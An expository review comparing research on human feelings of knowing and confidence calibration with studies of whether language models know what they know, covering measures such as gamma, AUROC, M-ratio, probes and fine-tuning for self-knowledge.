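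A proposal from August 2026 would extend the comparison over time. A system that keeps memories between conversations would predict its own choices in later situations. Outside observers would make the same predictions after reading its past conversations, including more of that history than the system retained. The experimenters would keep the model version fixed and hide the predictions from the system so that it couldn't act to fulfil them. Nobody had run the experiment when the proposal appeared.

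Binder's team compared models with outsiders two years before the proposal, and both of Song's studies did so in 2025, so the proposal's complaint that experiments on machine introspection have no outside observers doesn't hold for the field as a whole. The complaint was based on posts under a single tag on one internet forum. A test across conversations would still add something, because the activations behind a choice that a system will make next week don't exist yet for it to inspect. To beat the observers, the system would need lasting information about its own tendencies or the ability to simulate the future situation. If it kept private notes about itself, the observers would need to read those too, or its advantage might come entirely from the notes.

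## How well people judge what they know

A student who can't recall the capital of Chile may still have a strong feeling of knowing and be sure she would pick it out of a list. An experimenter can check this feeling more easily than someone's stated reason for a choice, by showing her the list and seeing whether she picks Santiago. It isn't obvious how she could tell that the answer is in her memory when she can't recall it.

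### Hart's test

*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) introduced the standard procedure for testing the feeling of knowing. People first try to answer general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest. For each question they miss, they predict whether they would recognise the answer, and then they take a multiple-choice test on the missed questions, with options such as Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. If the feeling of knowing is accurate, they should do better on the questions whose answers they expected to recognise. Hart ran two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, and concluded that the feeling was a relatively accurate indicator of what they had in memory.

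Dozens of later experiments used this procedure or a variation on it. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, describe the standard finding as accuracy that is reliably above chance but far from perfect. In one of their experiments, 32 students answered questions until each had missed 21. The students then saw the missed questions three at a time and chose the ones whose answers they thought they were most likely to recognise, which gave a ranking of the questions for each student.

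The researchers scored the rankings with the gamma correlation, the usual measure in this field. It uses every pair of questions in which the student recognised one answer and failed to recognise the other:

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs in which she ranked the recognised answer higher, and D is the number in which she ranked it lower. Gamma is 1 if she always ranked the two correctly, 0 if she did no better than chance and −1 if she always ranked them the wrong way round. The average was 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.43), so the students put about 65% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

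The multiple-choice test probably makes the feeling of knowing look less accurate than it is. A student with no memory of an answer can still get it right by guessing or by ruling out the other options, and her low feeling of knowing then counts as a mistake.

### Other people as predictors

A student could predict their own memory better than chance just by knowing which questions are easy. *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance* (Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues, 1986) therefore compared each student's feeling of knowing with two predictions that used no information about that student. One was the average feeling of knowing that other people had reported for the same questions. The other was the share of people who had recalled each answer, a simple measure of difficulty. Each of the 168 students took one of four tests on the answers they had missed. Two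 were multiple-choice tests, one measured how well students relearned the answers, and one measured how quickly they could read an answer flashed on a screen.

| Predictor of a student's performance | Average gamma | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| How many other people knew the answer | 0.38 | 69% |
| The student's own feeling of knowing | 0.28 | 64% |
| Other people's feeling of knowing | 0.12 | 56% |

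The students' own feelings predicted their performance more accurately than other people's did, so they were using some information about themselves, perhaps something as ordinary as whether they had taken geography at school. But a table of how many people know each answer predicted a student's performance better than the student's own feelings did. The advantage was clear on the two multiple-choice tests and absent when students relearned the answers.

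The students lost to the table, which shows that whatever they knew about their own memories was less useful than knowing which questions are hard. They may still have had privileged access, because the table contained facts about other people that the students had never seen. Inconsistent judgements don't explain the loss, because students gave the same answer 83% of the time when the researchers repeated some of the comparisons. Most of the reversals involved questions they had ranked next to each other.

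### Predictions of recall and confidence in an answer

Psychologists also ask people to judge their knowledge at other points. People make a judgement of learning while they study. For example, after memorising a name to go with a face, they say how likely they are to recall the name later. They make a confidence judgement after answering a question, by saying how likely their answer is to be right. A feeling-of-knowing judgement comes between these two, when people who have failed to recall an answer predict whether they would recognise it.

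Judgements of learning, which are people's predictions of what they will later recall, are more accurate when made a while after studying than immediately afterwards, according to *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* (Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). A likely reason is that the material is still in mind straight after studying, so everything seems memorable. After a delay, people have to try to retrieve it, which resembles the later test.

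### Scoring confidence

Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten questions and get six right. Ana says she is 60% sure every time. Ben says 95% when he is right and 85% when he is wrong.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 60% | 91% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0 | 31 points |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity. Ben is far too confident, but he is always surer of his right answers than of his wrong ones.

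AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures sensitivity. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, so Ana scores 0.5. Gamma leaves ties out, which makes Ben's gamma 1 and Ana's undefined.

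The Brier score combines calibration and sensitivity. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who expressed no opinion, by saying 50% every time, would score 0.25, which is better than Ben's score even though Ben has perfect sensitivity.

Computer scientists often report expected calibration error instead. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Ben's gaps are 5 points for the six answers he rated at 95% and 85 points for the four he rated at 85%, so his error is 37 points. This is more than the 31 points in the table because a simple average lets his slight underconfidence when right offset some of his overconfidence when wrong.

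Which fault matters more depends on what the listener knows. Someone who had worked with Ben for a month could learn to reject every answer he rated at 85%, but no amount of experience would help them find Ana's mistakes. A listener who hears from Ben only once, as a jury hears an eyewitness, can't learn how he uses the scale.

### Allowing for skill

Sensitivity also depends on how good someone is at the task. A person who can barely do it must answer and rate her confidence using the same poor evidence, so she may seem bad at judging herself even if her only problem is with the task. To correct for this, researchers use signal detection theory, which treats each decision as a reading of noisy evidence.

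Take a memory test in which people see a face with a name and say whether the pair is one they studied or a rearranged one. The theory assumes that studied pairs tend to produce stronger evidence than rearranged ones, but that the two ranges overlap. A person's skill, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two ranges, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

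The hit rate is the share of studied pairs that the participant calls studied, and the false-alarm rate is the share of rearranged pairs that she calls studied. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. d′ is about 1 with 69% hits and 31% false alarms, and about 2 with 84% hits and 16% false alarms.

If two people, one with a d′ of 1 and the other with a d′ of 2, use all of this evidence perfectly when they rate their confidence, the theory predicts an AUROC of about 0.66 for the first and about 0.80 for the second. Both rate their confidence as well as their evidence allows, but a researcher who looked only at AUROC would conclude that the more skilled person knew herself better.

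Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings a person gave, which puts confidence on the same scale as skill. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes it as the proportion of the available information that someone has used in judging confidence, with 1 as the ideal. A person with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1 has an M-ratio of 0.5. Another with a d′ of 1 and a meta-d′ of 0.8 has an M-ratio of 0.8, so she uses a larger proportion of the information available to her, even though that information is weaker.

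*Comparing event-related potentials of retrospective and prospective metacognitive judgments* reports average ratios for people. For the feeling of knowing, the ratio was 0.49 for newly learned material and 0.25 for general facts. For confidence after an answer, it was 0.73 for newly learned material and 0.56 for general facts. Neither difference between the two kinds of material was statistically significant, so the figures are best treated as rough estimates.

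Research on ageing shows how easily differences in memory can be mistaken for differences in self-knowledge. Devaluez, Mazancieux and Souchay (2023), in *Episodic and semantic feeling-of-knowing in aging*, combined 20 experiments comparing younger and older adults. For general facts, the two groups' feelings of knowing were equally accurate. For newly learned material, usually word pairs, older adults' feelings of knowing were less accurate by about half a standard deviation. But older adults also remembered fewer of the pairs, so poorer memory may explain some of the gap.

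The researchers then looked at individual scores from six of their own laboratory's studies, in which the gap was 0.78 standard deviations. When they compared the older people who had the best recognition scores to the younger people who had the worst, the gap shrank to 0.09, which was indistinguishable from zero. Part of the original gap may have been an artefact of guessing, which lowers gamma and is more common among people who remember less. Some of it may also have been real, because someone who remembers a word pair poorly has less to base a judgement on.

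### Doubts about the M-ratio

The M-ratio seems to be only partly independent of skill and of how readily people claim to be sure, although it became popular because it was supposed to be independent of both. *Measuring metacognitive performance* found that it still varies somewhat with skill, though much less than meta-d′ minus d′ does. It also found that the same person could get quite different scores on two tests of the usual length. Pournaghdali and colleagues add that people's general level of confidence may affect the M-ratio.

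The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is least stable when people do badly on the task. *metasignal* (2026), which describes a software package for these measures, warns about small samples and denominators close to zero. An error of 0.2 in estimating meta-d′ changes the ratio by 0.1 if d′ is 2, but by 2 if d′ is 0.1.

No replacement for the M-ratio is clearly better. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* accepts the criticisms of the M-ratio but points out that critics rarely put the alternatives through the same tests. It tested them and found that three performed about as well as the M-ratio, while the rest were worse in at least one important way. A person's general level of confidence affects one of the three, meta-noise, in the opposite direction from the M-ratio, so there is a good case for reporting both.

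The M-ratio doesn't suit open questions such as "What is the capital of Delaware?", which tests of language models often use. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) explains that d′ requires a choice between two fixed categories, and typing an answer isn't such a choice. Researchers can still calculate d′ by treating "right" and "wrong" as the categories. But d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of correctness and confidence, so the ratio comes out near 1 almost regardless of how well subjects judge themselves.

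### Overconfidence

Steyvers and Peters describe overconfidence as a long-observed tendency in people, but its size depends heavily on the questions. Suppose someone averages 70% confidence on a hard set of questions and gets 55% right, then averages 80% confidence on an easy set and gets 90% right. She is overconfident by 15 points on the hard set and underconfident by 10 on the easy one. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder.

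Part of the effect may come from the scale. Even a pure guess between two options deserves 50% confidence, so experimenters often let people answer only between 50% and 100%. On this scale, people who misjudge their confidence can only be overconfident on questions so hard that everyone is guessing, and only underconfident on questions that everyone gets right. Even people with no general tendency to overrate themselves should therefore show some overconfidence on hard questions, so a single figure for human overconfidence would mean little without the difficulty of the questions.

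Judgements of learning are similarly mixed. Pournaghdali and colleagues describe three experiments by Hertzog's team in which young adults consistently underestimated how much they would recall. In another series of experiments, by Connor and colleagues, older adults overestimated their recall after studying word pairs once, but were better calibrated when they could study each pair twice.

A person may also have good reasons to state a confidence that doesn't match her accuracy. It can make sense to understate her confidence when a confident mistake would have serious consequences. According to Steyvers and Peters, feedback and practice in reflecting on one's reasoning can reduce mismatches that are just errors.

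### Where the feeling of knowing comes from

Hart thought that memory contains a monitor, which can detect that an answer is stored even when the person fails to retrieve it. This would save people the effort of searching for answers that aren't there. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares the monitor to the directory on a computer disk, which shows whether a file exists without anyone having to open it.

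People search longer when they have a stronger feeling of knowing. Nelson and colleagues found a substantial positive link for questions people had left unanswered, but no link or a negative one for questions where they had guessed wrong. But people rated their feeling of knowing after they had finished searching, so a long search might have turned up fragments of the answer that then caused the feeling.

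Other psychologists think that people infer what they know from cues, such as how familiar the question seems. Reder and Ritter's 1992 study is among those suggesting that a person's first, quick feeling of knowing can depend more on familiar words in the question than on whether the person can recall the answer. Familiarity is often a good cue. Someone who travels a lot in Central America will find a question about Nicaragua's currency familiar, and she is also more likely than most people to know the answer. But familiarity would mislead her if she had only heard the question before and never learned the answer.

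Koriat argues that the feeling of knowing depends on how much comes to mind during a memory search, and how easily. Someone trying to recall a name may think of its first letter, its rhythm or a similar name. He also argues that people can't directly check whether any of this material is correct.

A 1973 experiment by Blake seems to support him. People memorised three letters, such as LBN, and later tried to recall them. If they got any wrong, they said whether they would recognise the set. They said yes 32% of the time when they had none of the letters right and 73% of the time when they had two right. But Blake required everyone to give three letters and counted only the correct ones. Koriat objects that this makes the explanation circular, because people would have to know which of their letters were correct before the correct ones could raise their confidence.

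Koriat has a similar complaint about Hart's procedure. Suppose the question asks for the tiny principality between France and Spain. If people answer "Andorra", the experimenter moves on. If they answer "Liechtenstein", the experimenter asks whether they would recognise the right answer, which tells them that theirs was wrong. If they had been hesitating between the two, they now know the answer. In his own experiments, Koriat had people memorise four letters, let them report as many or as few as they liked, and asked about their feeling of knowing every time. He concluded that the results count against the idea that people have a monitor with direct access to memory.

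Koriat argues that people's feelings about what they know can be accurate even if they can't check what comes to mind, because most of what comes to mind is correct. Suppose someone predicts that she will know the answer on a later test if any answer occurs to her now, and that she won't if none does. An answer occurs to her for 60 of 100 questions, 48 of those answers are right, and she gives the same answers on the test. Her predictions will be right for 80% of the questions where she predicted success and all 40 where she predicted failure, even though she never checked an answer.

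Now suppose the questions are deceptive, like "What is the capital of Australia?", which makes many people think of Sydney. If only 12 of her 60 answers are right, her predictions of success under the same rule are correct only 20% of the time. A monitor that detected the right answer in memory should not make this error.

Koriat tested this in the 1970s by asking people to match pairs of opposites in English with pairs in unrelated languages. Stronger feelings of knowing went with correct matches on items that most people got right, but with incorrect matches on items that most people got wrong. *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* (Koriat, 1995) found much the same with general-knowledge questions. The feeling predicted recognition when the answers that came to people's minds were mostly right, but was useless or misleading when they were mostly wrong.

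The claim that only the amount of information matters may be too strong. In *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*, Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016) asked 26 people for their feeling of knowing and then for any partial knowledge. The feeling tracked correct but not incorrect partial knowledge. The study is small, and Koriat's account might explain the result, since it includes how easily information comes to mind, and correct fragments may come more easily than false ones. Familiarity and partial recall could also both contribute, as Koriat later proposed with Ravit Levy-Sadot.

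These experiments make it unlikely that people judge what they know by reading their memory directly. Koriat (2000), in *The Feeling of Knowing*, concludes that people arrive at the feeling by inference, without intending to and without noticing the steps. Nisbett and Wilson also traced the reasons people give for their choices to inference. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, point out that people may report low confidence because a question looks difficult, regardless of what they know about it. This can improve their scores on tests of self-knowledge without any access to their own knowledge.

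But some cues are easier for an outsider to use than others. Anyone can see that a question about Nicaragua's currency looks hard, but only the person trying to answer it can tell whether the first letter has just come to mind, unless she says so. She could have privileged access to the evidence for her judgement even if she has no direct access to the memory. That would fit the 1986 comparison, in which students' own predictions of their performance were more accurate than predictions based on other people's feelings of knowing, although the students' schooling could also explain that advantage.

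## How well language models judge what they know

When a language model reports 90% confidence in an answer, it may be drawing on information about its own knowledge, or it may just be recognising an easy question. Psychologists face the same problem when a student feels sure she knows the capital of Chile. Researchers can measure confidence in more ways in a model than in a person, and the result depends on the method.

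### Three kinds of confidence

A model choosing among four capitals gives each option a probability before the software picks one. If Santiago gets 0.8, researchers can take 80% as the model's confidence in that answer. Open questions need another method, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. Steyvers and Peters describe one called p(true). After the model answers, researchers ask it separately whether that answer is true and compare the probabilities of the replies "true" and "false". They can also ask the original question many times and count how often the answer stays the same.

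Researchers can also ask the model how sure it is. Its reply is a self-report, and it is the only measure of the model's confidence that most users see.

Finally, researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's activations whether its answer will be right. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about how likely the model is to be right, but the model may be unable to use that information or put it into words.

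According to Steyvers and Peters, a model's probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than its stated confidence does. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than probabilities in GPT-4o and two Llama models. Both can be true, because separating right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity) is different from matching confidence to accuracy (calibration). Probabilities are also hard to interpret when a model reasons in writing first. Once it has written "therefore the answer should be C", it will give C a high probability, however low that probability was earlier.

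Stated confidence also depends on the rating scale. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and over 75% of the ratings fell on three numbers. A scale from 0 to 20 consistently gave better M-ratios. The survey also reports M-ratios of about 0.62 to 0.92 for stated confidence and 0.85 to 1.05 for confidence based on probabilities. The top of each range is above people's average M-ratios for confidence rated after answering, but the figures come from different models and tasks, and the M-ratio is unreliable on open questions.

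### What training did to confidence

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models could estimate fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice questions were right. They also trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know".

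P(IK) is the closest model equivalent of a feeling of knowing, but it is an easier test. Hart asked people to judge their feeling of knowing only for questions they had just failed to answer, which excluded the questions everyone could answer. P(IK) covers every question, so a model can score well by telling easy questions from hard ones.

Developers have since put much more effort into training models to be helpful assistants, and some of this training encourages overconfidence. Steyvers and Peters report that the people who rate answers during training tend to mark down answers that express uncertainty. Automatic scoring can have the same effect. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model trained to maximise its score will always guess.

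There is less evidence that this training makes models worse at telling what they know from what they don't. Liu and colleagues describe a comparison of Llama 3 models before and after assistant training. Skill and metacognitive sensitivity barely changed, and the M-ratio fell slightly, mostly on science questions. In this family at least, the models' confidence was almost as informative after training as before.

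### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, where they got 58.6% right, but underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension, where they did well. Psychologists find the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues give the same explanation for both.

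To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, researchers told models a person's sex and minimum age and asked them to guess the person's age at death. The models then gave the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the real probability from US life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models were 34.2% confident and had a 9.6% chance of being right. When it had to be within 20 years, they were 80.5% confident and had a 92% chance.

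| Lifespan guesses | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average chance of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between confidence and the real chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The five reasoning models were much better calibrated than the six chat models, although their guesses were hardly any better. The right confidence on this task depends only on the guess and on how long people live, so a model that had learned the life tables well could be perfectly calibrated without any self-knowledge.

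Liu and colleagues cite a study in which long written reasoning improved models' answers but made the models worse at telling which answers were right. The study covered only tasks that involve manipulating digits.

Park and colleagues tested something closer to a feeling of knowing. They asked models trivia questions in one set of conversations and, in another, asked the models whether they knew the answers. The two middle columns below are calculated from the percentages they published. Sensitivity is the difference between the z-scores of those columns, as in the formula for d′.

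| Model | Answers right | Claimed to know, when right | Claimed to know, when wrong | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |

All three models usually claimed to know an answer even when they didn't. Gemini's claims matched its results 91% of the time, the highest rate of the three, but it would have done slightly better by claiming to know every answer. Claude was more cautious, but when it said it didn't know an answer, it got the question right 82% of the time.

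Other recent tests also find that more accurate models aren't reliably better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 15 models 200 questions and found that the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and that newer models weren't always better than older ones. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, but one person can't represent people in general. Şenol, Bernard and Liu's *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) asked 14 models 3,000 questions that they had little or no chance of answering, about invented people, events after their training ended, very obscure facts and details missing from a document. The models scored between 0.31 and 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines restraint with calibration. Those that held back more often weren't reliably better calibrated when they did answer, though 14 models are too few to settle this.

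A model's confidence in an answer can also depend on who gave it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were consistently more confident in answers presented as their own than in answers presented as a user's. For one group of wrong answers, their confidence was close to 0% when the answers were presented as the user's and up to 60% when they were presented as the model's own. This difference can't come from knowledge of the subject, and it is a problem for anyone who asks a chatbot to check its own work.

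### People and chatbots on the same tasks

In *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Trent Cash, Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues gave the same tasks to people, ChatGPT, Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini) and two Claude models, Sonnet and Haiku. The five studies covered American football results, the Oscars, a drawing game like Pictionary, trivia, and life at a university, with samples of 502, 109, 164, 110 and 110. An earlier poster by Cash and colleagues describes three of the tasks in more detail.

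| Task | People | Chatbots | Calibration | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, ten weeks of games | 50 a week | ChatGPT and Bard | People slightly underconfident, ChatGPT well calibrated, Bard marginally overconfident | 0.05 to 0.24, no clear differences |
| Oscars, nine categories | 90 | ChatGPT and Gemini, 10 runs each | People overconfident, both chatbots reported as well calibrated | 0.52 to 0.60, no clear differences |
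| Drawing game, 20 rounds | 150 | ChatGPT and Gemini, 30 runs each | All overconfident before playing | ChatGPT 0.61, people and Gemini 0.17 |

A gamma of 0.61 means ChatGPT put about 80% of pairs in the right order, compared with 58% or 59% for people. This is the clearest advantage for a chatbot in the three tasks. The calibration results are weaker than they look. ChatGPT counted as well calibrated on the Oscars because its overconfidence wasn't statistically significant, but its overconfidence was larger than people's (0.44 standard deviations versus 0.31). With only ten runs, the researchers had little chance of detecting it.

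*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* concludes that, across all five studies, chatbots were slightly better calibrated than people on average, but not consistently better or worse. The two Claude models tended to do better than people, while ChatGPT and Gemini varied more. Steyvers and Peters list overconfidence and similar levels of sensitivity among the similarities between people and models.

People and chatbots differed more clearly after the task, when the researchers asked them how well they had done. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an article by Bittel published by Carnegie Mellon University, reports that Gemini predicted it would identify 10.03 of 20 sketches in the drawing game. It identified 0.93 on average, then estimated that it had identified 14.40. ChatGPT also became more overconfident after playing. Cash says that people typically adjust, so someone who expects 18 right answers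 and gets 15 might guess 16 afterwards.

People became less overconfident after playing the drawing game, but the change was small enough to be due to chance, so the poster gives only weak support for the human half of this contrast. The evidence for the chatbots' failure is much stronger, at least for the versions tested. Data collection took two years, and all of the models are now old.

Trivia questions are closer to the feeling of knowing that Hart studied than football games and Oscar ceremonies are. Predicting those events takes a different kind of judgement. Nobody has the result in memory, so good calibration depends on knowing how often favourites win.

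Few experiments give people and models the memory tasks that psychologists use. In one, Huff and Ulakci (2025), in *Judgments of learning distinguish humans from large language models in predicting memory*, showed people and ChatGPT models pairs of sentences. Each pair contained a garden-path sentence, which leads readers to a wrong interpretation at first, like "The old man the boats," and another sentence that either fitted it or didn't. People's judgements of learning predicted memory, but the models' judgements mostly did not. Liu and colleagues point out that this result may not apply to newer GPT models or to other companies' models.

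The comparison is also hard to interpret. Huff and Ulakci tested whether models' judgements align with human ones, and a model could misjudge what people forget without misjudging itself. A model also doesn't forget a sentence overnight as a person does. It can reread the sentence while it is in context, but can't recall it afterwards unless it learned the sentence in training. A closer equivalent would be to train a model on new facts, ask it which ones it will be able to recall after further training, and then do that training and test its recall.

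### One model's confidence and another's success

A model can be well calibrated without knowing anything about itself in particular, if it has learned which questions language models in general tend to get wrong. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested this possibility on 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models said yes or no to whether they could answer each of a set of questions on general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming.

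Suppose one model says yes to 80% of the questions and another to 40%. If the first model also says yes to every question in that 40%, the two agree about which questions are hard and differ only in how confident they must be to say yes. Moran and Whiting found roughly this pattern on factual questions. On the general-knowledge set, a single shared scale of difficulty accounted for about 55% of the variation in the models' confidence.

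They then compared the models in pairs. If Claude says it can answer a question and Gemini says it can't, Claude should be more likely than Gemini to get it right. Moran and Whiting measured this with a correlation that would be 0 if confidence did not predict which model would do better. The correlation averaged only 0.037 for general knowledge, and it disappeared when they compared only models of similar accuracy. Claude's confidence predicted Gemini's performance about as well as it predicted Claude's.

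Mathematics seemed to be an exception, with an average of 0.072 that held up between equally accurate models. But the relationship was significant only between a reasoning model and one without reasoning training. When Moran and Whiting read the responses, they found that reasoning models often solved the problem before saying whether they could. This is a sensible way to answer, but it doesn't involve a model knowing its abilities without using them. A student who works out a sum and then says she can do it has shown that she can add, but any observer who can add could have checked the sum too.

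For each set, Moran and Whiting asked one or two models each yes-or-no question 20 times and used the share of yes answers as a measure of confidence. They compared this measure with the average answer from all the models. The table gives the AUROC for three of these comparisons (0.5 is chance).

| Model and questions | Its own confidence | All models' average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, general knowledge | 0.622 | 0.750 |
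| GPT-4o, general knowledge | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 0.630 | 0.742 |

The average did better in six of seven comparisons and almost tied in the other. In 1986, Nelson and colleagues had found the opposite with students, whose own feelings of knowing predicted their performance better than other people's did. But the two experiments aren't fully comparable, because the students judged only questions they had missed, while the models judged every question, including many that were easy or impossible for all of them. A question's general difficulty therefore matters more in the model experiment, which makes other models' opinions more useful.

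Models also differ somewhat from people in which items they find difficult. In the study by Cash's team, models tended to be confident about the same items as each other and to get the same ones right. They agreed with people on the drawing game and the campus questions, but only slightly and inconsistently on trivia. Another model would therefore often be a better guide than a person to which items a model will get wrong.

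Models may also have more information than their final answer shows. Moran and Whiting built a simple classifier that counted features of the text a model wrote while deciding whether it could answer, including words such as "maybe", "wait" and "stuck". On three of the six sets of questions, the classifier predicted the model's success better than the model's own verdict did. On legal questions, Gemini Flash's confidence scored 0.474, slightly worse than guessing, while the classifier scored 0.788. Some of the classifier's success came from the question, since it scored 0.662 on the legal set using the question alone. Fiala and Nichols argued that when people confabulate, their hesitation can likewise be more informative than the reason they give.

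Yes-or-no answers are a coarse measure of confidence. A model that is 95% sure of one answer and 60% sure of another answers yes to both, so the format could hide some knowledge specific to that model. The result is strong evidence about how these models answer direct questions, but weaker evidence about what their activations contain.

### Where a model's own signal helps

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for private information in models' activations. They gave questions to three models of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and trained probes to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. Some probes used that model's own activations, and others used a different model's activations on the same question. If a model has private information about whether it will answer correctly, probes using its own activations should predict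 better.

On the full sets of questions, a model's own activations generally didn't predict its success better than another model's activations did. But the models got the same questions right or wrong about 80% of the time on factual questions and 75% in mathematics, so a probe could predict Qwen's success from Llama's activations just by detecting whether Llama would succeed. Ashuach and colleagues then scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations gave better predictions, by about 5%, in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but they gave no advantage in mathematics.

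This way of choosing questions exaggerates the advantage. If Llama's activations contain signs that Llama will succeed, a probe will have learned to treat them as signs that Qwen will succeed too. On the chosen questions Llama succeeds exactly when Qwen fails, so those signs push the probe toward wrong predictions. But the advantage would not exist if the activations contained no private information, so the 5% is best read as evidence that such information exists, not as a measure of how much there is.

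The difference between facts and mathematics fits cue-based accounts of human feelings of knowing. Anyone can use general difficulty as a cue, but only the person trying to recall a fact notices fragments of it coming to mind. Ashuach and colleagues think something similar happens in a model. The advantage on factual questions appeared in the early to middle layers and grew in later ones, as they would expect if the model was gradually retrieving a memory. A mathematics problem may have no stored answer to retrieve, so before the model starts work, its activations may contain little information beyond how hard the problem looks. However, Ashuach and colleagues found the factual advantage using a probe, and their experiment doesn't show that a model can report it.

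### Training a model to predict its own success

Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, returned to Kadavath's idea of asking a model for its confidence before it answers. They tested ten small open models on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy (0.04). They then fine-tuned copies of the models, each with a probe attached, to predict the original model's accuracy. The correlation rose to 0.73 on topics left out of the training.

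They wanted to know what the models had learned, so they also measured how concentrated each model's probabilities were on one option. They called this output consistency:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when all the options are equally likely. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts it all on one option. Suppose a model has four options for the capital of Australia and gives Sydney a probability of 0.97 and the other three, including Canberra, 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88, but its accuracy, the probability it gives to the right answer, is 0.01.

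On the held-out medical topics, one Qwen model's trained confidence correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. Its confidence was often high when it consistently chose the same wrong answer. In arithmetic, confidence followed accuracy (0.99) more closely than consistency (0.84). Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the test questions were to the training data. The held-out arithmetic problems closely resembled the ones in training, while a medical topic such as ophthalmology was new. When they tested arithmetic-trained models on medical or science questions, confidence again followed consistency.

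They call the use of consistency first-person metacognition, because it depends on the model's own state, and compare the other ability to that of an observer who has learned the model's track record. Judging by track record is more accurate on familiar subjects but doesn't transfer to new ones. Judging by consistency does transfer, but it misses errors the model makes every time.

People had the same trouble with Koriat's deceptive questions. Steyvers and Peters note that Koriat later proposed self-consistency as a basis for human confidence, and Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which people's confidence in what they saw followed their consistency more closely than their accuracy. This link between confidence and consistency is one of the better parallels between people and models in this field, because it predicts which mistakes each will fail to detect.

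Consistency is information about the model itself, but an outsider can measure it by asking the same question several times. A copy of the model, however, can estimate it in one step, without answering the question. That might meet Song and colleagues' definition of privileged access, which compares the model with an outsider using no more computation. To find out, researchers would have to train a different model on the same task and see whether it predicted the first model's consistency equally well.

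Park and colleagues trained models to say whether they knew an answer, instead of reading their confidence with a probe. They make many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its parameters. Each copy answers a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, says whether it knows the answer. A copy earns two points if it claims to know and answers correctly, none if it claims to know and answers wrongly, and one point in any other case. The researchers then shift the original model towards the copies that scored best, and repeat. They had to reward right answers as well as accurate claims, because otherwise a model could get full marks by answering everything wrong and saying it knew nothing.

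Sensitivity rose from 0.29 to 1.02 in the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and from 0.04 to 0.92 in Google's Gemma 3 4B. This made the Qwen model slightly more sensitive than GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it answered only 51% of the questions correctly.

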